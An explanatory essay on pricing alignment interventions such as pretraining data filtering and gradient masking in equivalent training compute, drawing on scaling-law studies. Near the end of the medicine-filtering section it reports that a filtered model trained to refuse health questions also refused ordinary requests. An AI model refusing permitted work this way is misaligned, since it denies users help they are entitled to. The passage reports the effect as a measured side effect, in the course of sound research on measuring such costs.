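# Deciding which capabilities count when pricing an alignment intervention in compute

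## What does it mean to price an alignment intervention in compute?

An AI model is aligned to the extent that it does what its developers and users intend and avoids causing harm. An alignment intervention is a change that developers make to a model's training data, training method or weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output) in order to make it more aligned. For example, a developer might delete articles about dangerous pathogens from the training text, or train a finished model to refuse certain requests. Such changes often have side effects. A model trained without the pathogen articles may also know less about medicine, and one trained to refuse certain requests may also refuse harmless ones.

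This cost is usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The forum LessWrong defines it broadly as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned one, whether in developers' time, compute or lost performance. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, while at the other, alignment destroys all performance and the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. Most cases presumably lie in between. Somebody has to know how large the tax is to pursue either of the two responses Christiano distinguishes, which are getting companies and governments to pay it and doing research that lowers it.

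The simplest measure is a drop in benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a general evaluation suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. This drop is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because points on different benchmarks are different units. Suppose a model loses two points on a law exam and five on a set of programming problems. If a slightly larger training run would add five points in programming, but adding two points in law would take a run ten times the size, the law loss is worse. Training compute offers a common unit for comparing such losses.

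### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss measures its prediction error, so a lower loss is better. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over a test text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

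Loss falls with scale in a regular way. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes scaling laws as relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and training compute. These laws typically take the form of a power law, in which every doubling of compute shrinks the loss by the same percentage. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds an irreducible error that remains at any scale. Because the relationship is regular, a researcher can work backwards from a loss to the compute that would normally produce it.

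### From a loss to a compute penalty

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) converted losses into compute for a method that confines biology knowledge to a small set of weights during training and deletes those weights afterwards. They did this because raw losses are misleading, since lowering the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2.

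1. Train untreated models of several sizes. Theirs had 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters, with the same mix of Wikipedia text and twenty training tokens per parameter. By the approximation above, the largest run took about 56 times the compute of the smallest.
2. Measure each model's loss on one test set and fit the curve loss = a × C^(−b), where C is training compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and b is its steepness. Shilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of three subject areas.
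3. Take the treated model's loss on the same test set and solve for the compute at which the untreated line reaches it: C = (a / loss)^(1/b).
4. Compare the answer with the compute that went into the full untreated run, which is also the treated model's budget. The shortfall, as a percentage, is the compute penalty.

In an invented example, a developer trains a treated model with 100 units of compute, and it reaches a loss of 3.07 on some task. An untreated model trained with the same compute reaches 3.00. The untreated line, with b = 0.1, passes through 3.07 at 80 units, so the untreated model could match the treated one with 20% less compute. The penalty is therefore 20%, and the retained compute share is 0.80. The compute multiple is one divided by that share, or 1.25, which means the developer would need 125 units to train the treated model to a loss of 3.00.

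The penalty depends heavily on the steepness b. The retained share equals the ratio of the untreated loss to the treated loss, raised to the power 1/b. In the example that power is 10, so a loss gap of little more than 2% becomes a 20% penalty. On a task where b is 0.05, the same gap becomes a penalty of about 36%. This is sensible, because a given gap represents more compute when extra compute improves the loss only slightly, but the same power also magnifies measurement error.

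*Skaling* (2026) tests how well low-compute training runs predict high-compute ones. A simple power law, fitted to runs with a fixed ratio of data to parameters, predicted the loss with an error of about 0.8% when that ratio was near the optimum. This is a good fit by most standards, but with b = 0.1, a 0.8% error in loss becomes an error of about 8% in compute. That is more than the 5% penalty that Shilov and colleagues report for their method on general knowledge. Their case is easier than prediction at larger scale, because they interpolate within the range of models they trained and average the losses over three runs. Still, a penalty of a few percent needs an error bar before it can be relied on.

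Estimates of very large penalties have a different weakness, because they rely on extending the fitted line past the data. With a 56-fold range of compute, any penalty above about 98% puts the matching point below the smallest untreated model. Shilov and colleagues also leave the irreducible error out of their formula, which changes little inside the fitted range but could change a lot outside it.

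The same conversion works in principle with benchmark scores in place of loss, but scores are harder to use. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional approach, which relates compute to loss and then loss to the score through an S-shaped curve, and notes that the second fit is sensitive to its starting values and settings. Near the flat ends of the curve, the score barely changes with compute, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated compute. Rathi and Radford (2026) ran into a related problem in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, when they removed medical knowledge from models. Their smaller untreated models did too badly on the medical benchmarks to give any signal, so they compared losses across model sizes and used the benchmarks only for the largest models.

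Training after the main run complicates the conversion further, because it changes scores without adding much compute. Scores still depend on compute to some extent. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best score that models reach after such training, given their original compute, and found the relationship comparatively stable over time for four of six tasks. Loss is therefore easier to convert to compute, but scores are closer to what users care about. Shilov and colleagues themselves caution that loss may not reflect performance on real tasks.

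### When the penalty and the multiple come apart

The penalty compares an existing treated model with a curve through existing untreated models, whereas the multiple is a prediction about a larger treated model that nobody has trained. That prediction is correct only if the treated and untreated lines are parallel on the logarithmic graph, meaning that both kinds of model improve with compute at the same rate.

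Suppose the treated models in the invented example improve a little more slowly, with b = 0.08 instead of 0.1. The penalty at 100 units is still 20%, but the treated model now needs about 132 units to reach a loss of 3.00, instead of the 125 implied by the multiple. The error is much worse for larger penalties. A retained share of 0.01 implies a multiple of 100, but at b = 0.08 the treated model would need more than 300 times the original compute.

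The lines for treated and untreated models are not always parallel. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered medical content. On medical text, the filtered models' line was flatter than the baseline's, so the gap widened with scale, exceeding a factor of 7,000 for the largest models under the strongest filter. They describe this factor as the slowdown in training on filtered data, but they calculated it from the compute at which the *untreated* baseline matches the filtered model, so it is the reciprocal of the retained share. Because the filtered models' line is flatter, a filtered model would need to increase its compute by an even larger factor to catch up. The distinction is harmless here because the filter is meant to remove medical knowledge. For a skill that the model should keep, it could lead readers to underestimate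 the compute needed to repair the treated model.

Research on ordinary algorithmic progress gives mixed evidence on how common the problem is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. After they subtracted the irreducible error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, so no single multiplier describes the gap. But when they removed several post-2017 improvements from a modern Transformer, the steepness of its scaling curve hardly changed, and one multiplier works well for that comparison at every scale they tested. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have ended up with methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up.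 If so, there is some reason to worry that interventions tuned on small models might need proportionally more extra compute as models grow. Researchers can find out by training the treated model at more than one size, too.

### Where the method comes from

Pricing the tax in compute began with inference compute, the compute spent on running a finished model. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, separated performance taxes (the model gets worse at something) from development taxes (researchers' time, computing, payments for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (delay). A compute penalty covers only the performance tax, which Leike proposed to measure by the extra inference compute needed to restore the lost performance. If the aligned model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one to recover that performance,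 the tax is 100%.

Leike's other example was a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, for a stated tax of 40%. A comment on the January 2023 post *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* corrected this to 30%, because using four times the compute on 10% of tasks and the normal amount on the other 90% takes 130% of the normal total.

Inference compute is a suitable measure for a company that sells access to a model, because the company pays for it with every query. A developer pays for training compute once per model, so a 25% increase in training compute affects total spending very differently from a 25% increase in inference compute. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that a tax of 10x or even 100x could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research.

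The training-compute version comes from work on improvements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain to compare techniques that developers add after the main training run, such as giving a model a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. To calculate the gain, researchers add the technique to a model trained with compute C and measure its performance. They then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′/C. The same calculation works for an alignment intervention that reduces performance, but the gain is then below 1. In the invented example, C′ is 80 and C is 100, so the gain is 0.8, which is the same quantity as the retained compute share.

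Davidson and colleagues also noted that one could equally define the gain by the compute a technique saves at equal performance, and that the two definitions give different values whenever the gain varies with scale. The penalty and the multiple differ in the same way. They also cautioned that a high gain may only mean that extra training does little for that benchmark, and they found some of their own estimates for mathematics implausibly high, including one above a million. The equivalent mistake for an intervention is to read a trivial loss on such a benchmark as a very large penalty.

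Their most important warning is that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, because many techniques help in only one domain, while extra training tends to help nearly everywhere. For example, Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on benchmarks for factual knowledge and mathematics but roughly none on translation.

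Losses can be just as narrow. A 20% penalty on one task can leave other skills unaffected, whereas throwing away 20% of a training run would make the model worse at almost everything. The same treated model can have very different penalties on different tasks, so a tiny penalty on one test set doesn't establish a low price for the intervention. To get from these task prices to a price for the intervention, a developer has to decide which losses to leave out because they were the purpose, how much weight to give each remaining skill, and how to combine the results, since averaging the penalties and averaging the multiples give different totals.

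## How much does the price vary from task to task?

An intervention that barely affects performance on one task can severely reduce it on another. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from small language models, the compute penalty ranged from −15% to 99%, depending on the removal method and the test set. A negative penalty means that the treated model did better than the untreated one.

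### Removing biology in three ways

Their full-sized model had 254 million parameters and trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article a topic. The researchers wanted to remove knowledge of biology, the target domain, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The adjacent domain consisted of medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which are close to biology but which a developer would want to keep. Articles on culture, geography, and history and society tested general knowledge. None of the three test sets included mathematics, physics or computing, so the "general" test covers a narrower range of subjects than its name suggests.

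The two simpler methods filter the training text. A weak filter deletes the articles that the classifier labels as biology, and a strict filter also deletes those on adjacent subjects. Because the classifier labels whole articles, the weak filter lets some biology through. For example, an article about an antibiotic may be labeled as medicine but explain a lot about bacteria.

The third method, selective gradient masking, keeps all the text but controls which weights learn from it.

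1. Before training, the researchers reserve a small part of every layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model trains on a biology article, the training program calculates an adjustment for every weight, as usual, but then cancels the adjustments outside the reserved part. Only the reserved weights learn from the article.
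3. For a random tenth of the other articles, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. The remaining nine tenths train the whole model normally.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which deletes what those weights learned.

The method is attractive mainly because it tolerates bad labels. Once the reserved weights have specialised, they also tend to absorb biology from articles not labelled as biology. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and withheld the label from up to 40% of the Spanish text. Their largest model in that experiment, with 64 million parameters, kept only as much Spanish as ordinary training would have extracted from 2% or less of the unlabelled stories.

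In the Wikipedia experiment, all three treated models had the same compute budget as the untreated one. Their compute penalties were:

| Method | Biology (target) | Medicine, chemistry, environment (adjacent) | Culture, geography, history (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The biology column measures the intervention's success rather than its side effects, because the removal was intended. The 99% is a rough figure because it is beyond the range of the untreated models that the researchers trained.

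The negative figures come partly from the fixed budget. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the untreated one, so other text, including more on culture, geography and history, replaced the deleted articles. A penalty of −10% means that the untreated model would need 10% more compute to match the filtered one. Replacement looks too small to explain the whole gain, because deleting 3.7% of the text makes room for only about 4% more of everything else. The rest of the weak filter's gain might come from weights that no longer have to store biology, or from measurement error.

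Masking has no such benefit, because it spends compute on biology articles and then throws the result away. The 3.7% of tokens with a biology label teach nothing to the weights that survive, and that alone would account for most of the 5% penalty on general knowledge. (Shilov and colleagues give this figure as 6% in places, a difference too small to matter given the likely error.)

The ranking of the three methods depends on which tasks are tested. On general knowledge, the strict filter loses the least compute and masking the most. On adjacent subjects, the strict filter is by far the worst, with a compute multiple of about 3, compared with 1.6 for masking and 1.08 for the weak filter. A developer who tested only general knowledge would choose the strict filter and might not notice that the model had lost two thirds of its effective training in medicine and chemistry.

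On these numbers, the weak filter has a smaller compute penalty than strict filtering or masking, and it was only slightly less resistant to retraining. Shilov and colleagues retrained the finished models on a mixture containing biology until each matched the untreated model's biology loss. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million biology tokens, while the strictly filtered and masked models each needed 92 million. A model treated with a standard unlearning method, which alters the weights after training, needed only 13 million. The argument for masking is mostly about larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that escape a filter. These experiments were too small to settle whether they would.

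The price also depends on details of the method. An earlier technique, which also steers biology into reserved weights but interferes more with the rest of training, finished training at roughly the loss that the weakly filtered model reached after 20% of training. Another variant of masking reserved more weights and loosened the restrictions on what biology text could update, and its biology penalty after deletion was 88% instead of 99%.

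All these figures describe loss on Wikipedia articles. The models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, so nobody knows whether a 38% penalty on medical text would mean noticeably worse answers to medical questions. Biology also made up a larger share of the training text than hazardous material probably would. Masking a smaller target would waste less text, and the penalty on general knowledge might well shrink.

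### Overlap between the task and the change

In the masking row, the penalty is 99% for biology, 38% for adjacent subjects and 5% for more distant ones. This is probably because models also learn some medicine and chemistry from biology text, but very little geography. The weak filter's results support this explanation. Performance on adjacent subjects falls by the equivalent of 7% of compute, although the filter removes no articles labeled as adjacent and the model trains on slightly more of them.

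Masking has a larger compute penalty in medicine, even though the model trains on every adjacent article. The reserved weights probably absorb part of what the model learns from those articles, and deleting the weights at the end removes it. If so, this absorption explains both the method's tolerance for bad labels and its compute penalty in medicine. Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with military topics as the target and history, biography and transport as the related subjects. They report losses rather than compute penalties for that run, but the pattern was similar.

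Overlap can produce gains as well. InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, was a version of the language model GPT-3 that its developers had trained on human demonstrations and human ratings so that it would follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute GPT-3 would have needed to match it on different tests. Their estimates were:

- more than 3,900 times as much for following instructions, as judged by human raters;
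- more than 130 times as much on three benchmarks, one of truthfulness and two of summarisation;
- little or no gain on many other language benchmarks.

All of this used about 0.3% of the original training compute. The middle figure is the most solid because it rests on a direct comparison. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion, and both had trained on the same number of tokens. The largest figure multiplies two separate gains, one of at least 30 from the demonstrations and one of at least 130 from the ratings. Davidson and colleagues consider it too optimistic, because the second stage of training rewarded winning the raters' approval, which is also what the test measured. These are 2023 estimates about models that are now very old, but they show that an intervention can match the effect of thousands of times more training compute on the task it trains while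 adding nothing on a related benchmark.

Predicting which tasks overlap is harder. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested this with preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Yuan trained only a small set of weights added to Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using 549 pairs about company filings. In 378 pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers and dates. In the other 171, the preferred answer called the right software tool and the rejected one called a wrong tool.

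Yuan then measured accuracy on three tasks with 160 questions each, averaging over eight training runs that differed only in their random seed:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a company, section and date from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | 0.55 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | 3.52 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | 30.16 |

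These losses are measured in points of accuracy, not compute. Yuan did not train untreated models of different sizes, so there is no curve for converting one to the other. The study also did not test safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. It applied a common alignment technique to business data, and the results show how unevenly that technique can reduce accuracy across tasks, but they do not measure the effect of alignment in general.

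Yuan suggests that the sorting task suffered most because its answer, a bare label, is least like the long answers that the training favoured. That is plausible, but overlap between the training pairs and the tasks does not predict the results very well. The pairs included tool calls and no extraction, yet extraction performance held up better than tool calling. This may be partly because the content was familiar, since at least 81 of the 160 extraction questions concerned a company and section that also appeared in the training pairs. With only three tasks and no direct measure of similarity, the cause is still uncertain.

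Final accuracy on the sorting task also varied across the eight runs, from 49% to 77%, so the same recipe lowered accuracy by 17 to 45 points. A developer who measured only one run could easily misjudge the loss by a factor of two.

The scoring method also affected measured accuracy. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was about 62% under strict text matching, but most of the supposed errors were answers such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was about 99%.

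In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem across a much wider range of subjects. They compared models before and after almost 30 training stages on 12 benchmarks, which they divided into close to 100 subdomains. They counted how many answers to individual questions changed from right to wrong (forgetting) and how many from wrong to right, instead of comparing average scores.

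On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are due to luck. If two models guess at random on yes-or-no questions, 25% of the questions will look forgotten, because the first model gets half of them right and the second gets half of those wrong. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtracted the changes expected from guessing. If a model scores *p* before training and *q* afterwards on questions with *k* options, they estimate the share of questions that guessing turns from right to wrong as (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *q*).

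After instruction tuning (training a model to respond to ordinary requests), forgetting was low to moderate overall but spiked on questions about culture and factual knowledge. Performance in mathematics improved. Training a base model to reason at length produced larger gains in mathematics and logic, and the losses were again mainly in culture and knowledge. Larger models generally forgot less.

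A benchmark average can hide all of this. If a model loses 10% of the answers it used to get right and gains as many new ones, its score doesn't change and the compute penalty on that benchmark is zero. Somebody who relied on the lost answers would disagree. The subdomains don't have to be exotic for this to happen, either, because most broad benchmarks mix factual recall with reasoning. (How to combine gains and losses across separate tasks is a further problem.)

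Some of what Harmon and colleagues count as forgetting is a change in how models format their answers, not a loss of knowledge. Some models trained on code wrapped their answers in programs, and some reasoning models answered with a number where the test wanted the letter of an option. Strict scoring in Yuan's study produced the same kind of false loss. A developer can often fix a formatting habit with a few examples in the prompt, so converting such a loss into training compute would greatly overstate it. Most of the training that Harmon and colleagues studied was also meant to add skills rather than make models safer, so their results are better evidence of where losses tend to occur than of the size of any alignment tax.

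### How much a doubling of compute buys

Overlap determines how far performance falls, but the price in compute also depends on how quickly scores improve with extra training. Suppose an intervention lowers the score by 4 points on each of two benchmarks. On the first, doubling the training compute raises an untreated model's score by 2 points, so making up the loss takes two doublings, or 4 times the compute. On the second, a doubling adds 8 points, so making up the loss takes half a doubling, or 1.41 times the compute. As penalties, these are 75% and 29%.

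If an intervention lowers a benchmark score by *d* points and doubling compute raises it by *g* points, the compute multiple is 2^(*d*/*g*). This assumes that every doubling adds the same number of points, which is reasonable over a modest range of scores but fails near the top and bottom of a benchmark.

Davidson and colleagues used the same reasoning for a technique that improved a model's mathematics score by 8 points. A larger model with about 200 times the pre-training compute scored 20 points higher. Eight points are two fifths of 20, so the technique was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(2/5), or about 8. Each doubling of compute here raised the score by about 2.6 points.

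Because *g* is in the exponent, the compute equivalent of a loss rises steeply as *g* gets smaller. Yuan's 30-point loss on the sorting task would correspond to about 14 times the compute if a doubling added 8 points, and to about 35,000 times if it added 2. Either figure would be a guess without a measured value of *g* for that task. A small *g* also magnifies noise. A score near 50% on a 160-question test has a standard error of about 4 points, which at 2 points per doubling is a factor of 4 in compute. Tasks whose scores rise slowly with compute therefore need much larger test sets.

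The estimated gain can differ widely even between two mathematics benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated the value, in compute, of fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On MATH, a set of difficult problems, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat a model with 540 billion that lacked the fine-tuning, so they put the gain at more than 67 times the compute. On GSM8k, an easier set, even a fine-tuned model with 62 billion parameters fell slightly short of the 540-billion one, so the gain was less than 9 times. The fine-tuning may have helped more with hard problems, but part of the gap could also come from ordinary scaling improving performance on them so little.

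The best direct evidence on these rates comes from Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 models on three different collections of text, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and tracked the ratio between the losses on two subjects. If both losses follow power laws, so does their ratio:

loss on subject A / loss on subject B = γ × C^Δ

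Here C is training compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δ is the steepness of B's curve minus the steepness of A's. When Δ is zero, both subjects improve with compute at the same rate and the ratio stays constant. When Δ is negative, A improves faster.

On academic exam questions, loss fell at clearly different rates in different subjects. With one of the text collections, loss on science and technology fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute rose a hundredfold, while loss on the humanities fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. Loss on the humanities was 29% higher than on science and technology at the start, but about 3% higher at the end.

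These endpoints imply a steepness of about 0.098 for science and 0.146 for the humanities. If an intervention raised the loss by 5% in both, the compute penalty would be about 39% in science and 28% in the humanities. This difference is much smaller than the differences that overlap caused in the biology experiment. It comes from broad groups of subjects and fairly small models, and narrower tasks might differ more.

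Held and colleagues also tested written English from different countries and found that not every gap closes with scale. As compute grew, the gap between Canadian and American English narrowed slightly, the gap for Singaporean English stayed about the same, and Sri Lankan and Nigerian English fell further behind. Countries with more English speakers online tended to improve faster, which suggests that how much a capability improves with compute depends partly on how much of the training text covers it. Deleting text could therefore change how fast a capability improves as well as its starting level, as happened when Rathi and Radford filtered out medical content.

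The penalty may also depend on whether it is calculated from a series of increasingly large untreated models or by training a single untreated model for longer. When Held and colleagues added training text without enlarging the model, the gaps between regions hardly changed. When they enlarged the model on a fixed amount of text, the gaps changed much as they had when model and text grew together.

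Rates can also change over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found that the best mathematics score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute kept rising. A conversion fitted to last year's models could therefore misprice a drop in a current model's mathematics score.

Extra compute barely changes some measurements. Held and colleagues measured how much probability their models gave to statements expressing various risky tendencies. On one text collection, agreement with statements about resisting correction fell by 0.03 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a one-point change would convert to a compute factor of about 10^33, which no training run could test. If the untreated curve is that flat, the developer should report the change in its original units rather than converting it to compute.

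## Which losses were intended, and how are they kept off the bill?

A developer who filters biology out of a model's training text wants the model to get worse at biology, so it would make no sense to count that loss as a cost. The model may also get worse at medicine, though, and that loss does belong in the price. To keep them apart, the developer can follow a simple procedure:

1. Before training, write down what the target domain is, in enough detail to settle borderline subjects.
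2. Build separate tests for the target domain, the adjacent domain and general ability, and move any question that is in the wrong test.
3. Calculate the compute penalties on the adjacent and general tests. These are the price.
4. Report the loss on the target test beside the price, as the benefit that the developer bought.

A developer has to define which capabilities an intervention is meant to remove before training, because they may be tempted to adjust the definition afterwards. Suppose a developer filters out text on making viruses more infectious, and the model turns out to be bad at immunology. If nobody wrote down the target, the developer can decide that it included immunology all along and not count the loss.

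Whether a loss is intended or collateral depends on what the experiment set out to remove. Shilov and colleagues removed biology and counted a 38% penalty on medicine and other adjacent subjects as collateral damage. Rathi and Radford removed medicine and treated biology as the adjacent subject to protect, so for them a drop in medical knowledge was the intended result.

### Why the target loss stays out of the total

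Averaging the target loss with the other losses raises a filter's overall penalty the better the filter works. A useless filter might have penalties of 0% on the target, 5% on adjacent subjects and 5% on everything else, for an average of about 3%. A filter that removes the target almost completely, with penalties of 99%, 5% and 5%, averages about 36%, even though it does no more harm.

An intended loss can easily be counted as collateral by accident, because broad benchmarks often include questions on the knowledge being removed. MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, has one on virology. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, its overall MMLU score should fall a little, and someone who looks only at that score will mistake the intended loss for collateral loss.

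The opposite mistake is to subtract the target loss from the unintended losses because it is a benefit and both are measured in compute. A doctor who gets worse answers about drug interactions isn't helped by the model's ignorance of bioweapons. The value of that ignorance depends on how much harm the knowledge would have done, which training compute doesn't measure. Target losses can also be so large that subtracting them would cancel out almost any amount of damage to other capabilities.

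The slowdown factor, reported with a direct test of what the model can still do, expresses the target loss more clearly than the compute penalty does. A 30-fold slowdown is a penalty of 96.7% and a 7,000-fold slowdown is a penalty of 99.99%, so two very different filters look nearly the same.

### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford come close to carrying out the whole procedure. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute. They define medicine to include diagnosis, treatment, drugs, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology. They exclude psychiatry, epidemiology, public health, pregnancy and childcare, and non-medical biochemistry and genetics. A loss in immunology was therefore intended, while a loss in epidemiology would have been collateral. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary and mostly follows the topics in the medical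 exams they used as tests, but it is explicit enough for a reader to check whether a given loss was intended.

They measured loss on medical articles for the target, biology papers for the adjacent domain, and papers from other sciences and philosophy for general ability. They used a language model to delete non-medical articles from the medical set and medical papers from the other two.

They then trained models of six sizes on educational web pages and compared two kinds of filter. A document filter deletes every page that a classifier labels as medical. A token filter labels individual tokens, so it can cut a sentence about catheters out of a page about something else. The milder version of token filtering keeps the medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The stronger version also removes them from the context by replacing each one with a placeholder.

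Filtering whole documents was imprecise. The document classifier labeled 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. If those pages were of average length, the filter removed roughly 9% of the training text unnecessarily. It also missed a lot of medical text, because about 77% of all pages contained some medical tokens.

In the largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters, the document filter slowed training on medical text about 30-fold, while the stronger token filter slowed it more than 7,000-fold. The 7,000-fold figure is less certain because it lies far outside the range of compute that the untreated models cover, which is roughly 890-fold.

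The direct tests support the ranking. All the filtered models scored near chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. When the models wrote free-form answers to consumers' health questions, the token-filtered models were 10 to 20 times less likely than the untreated model to be correct, while the document-filtered model's accuracy fell less. The exam scores alone would have understated the difference between the filters.

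Outside medicine, the token-filtered models did slightly worse on biology questions and no worse on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. This is the pattern one would hope for, but the scores don't measure the effect in compute. Rathi and Radford state slowdowns only for medicine. They plot loss against compute for biology and general text, so they could calculate slowdowns there in the same way. This would be well worth doing, because a difference too small to notice on an exam can still represent a fair amount of training.

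Because both filters became more effective with scale, a developer should state the model size whenever it reports the benefit. It should do the same for the loss in biology, measured in compute, which could grow with scale if filtered models improve more slowly in the subject, or shrink if larger models get better at learning biology from the text that remains. Rathi and Radford favour better learning from the remaining text as the explanation for why aggressive filters worked better on larger models in their experiments, though such filters also did more damage to other capabilities.

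One collateral loss appeared only after further training, in which they taught the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. The document-filtered model then refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, which no test of biology or general knowledge would have revealed. It rarely refused ordinary requests when they trained it to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, so the problem may be easy to avoid. Still, the result is a reason to run the adjacent and general tests again on the finished model.

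### Two filters for dangerous knowledge

Medicine was only a substitute, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter deleted all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the text for a final stage richer in scientific papers. The weak filter did the same to the main text, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and deleted only 4.96% of that stage's text.

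Their target test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could contribute to building weapons. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions. For general ability they used MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

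| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |
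| Average of the last four | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain in average general ability comes from LAMBADA, and that score is volatile. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the unfiltered model starts at 51.87% on LAMBADA and 45.70% on MMLU. Measured against those figures, the weak filter gains about 2 points on LAMBADA instead of 7, and loses about 1 point on MMLU instead of 0.1. Brief training on multiple-choice questions then raised LAMBADA by 8 to 10 points in both models. Because LAMBADA scores change this much after training in a different format, they aren't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

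The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU might not be small when measured in compute, though EleutherAI, which led the work, calls it slight in its blog post summarizing *Deep Ignorance*. If doubling the training compute raised the MMLU score by 4 points, the loss would be a compute penalty of about 26%. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models at one size, so the actual gain per doubling is unknown.

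They used MMLU's high-school and college biology subjects as the adjacent test and excluded both from the general test. They left virology and medical genetics out of both tests because these subjects overlap too much with WMDP. This sensibly avoids counting intended losses against the intervention, but neither test would detect a loss of ordinary, useful virology.

The filter's mistakes also affected subjects that the benchmarks hardly cover. The weak filter deleted, for example, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. In one evaluation that included web pages, only 44% of the documents that the term list flagged were about the target. All four general benchmarks date from 2016 to 2020, so a model could forget most of what the pandemic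 did to the economy without losing many points. EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That seems right for standard benchmarks, but O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn that removing so much text may have effects that such benchmarks miss.

Anthropic's experiment had a broader target. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a small language model to score each document for harmfulness and deleted everything above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to chance. They tested adjacent knowledge with the chemistry and biology part of MMLU, and general capabilities with all of MMLU, prose, code and mathematics. At the threshold they chose, performance did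 not fall significantly on any of these tests, although the mathematics results were noisy.

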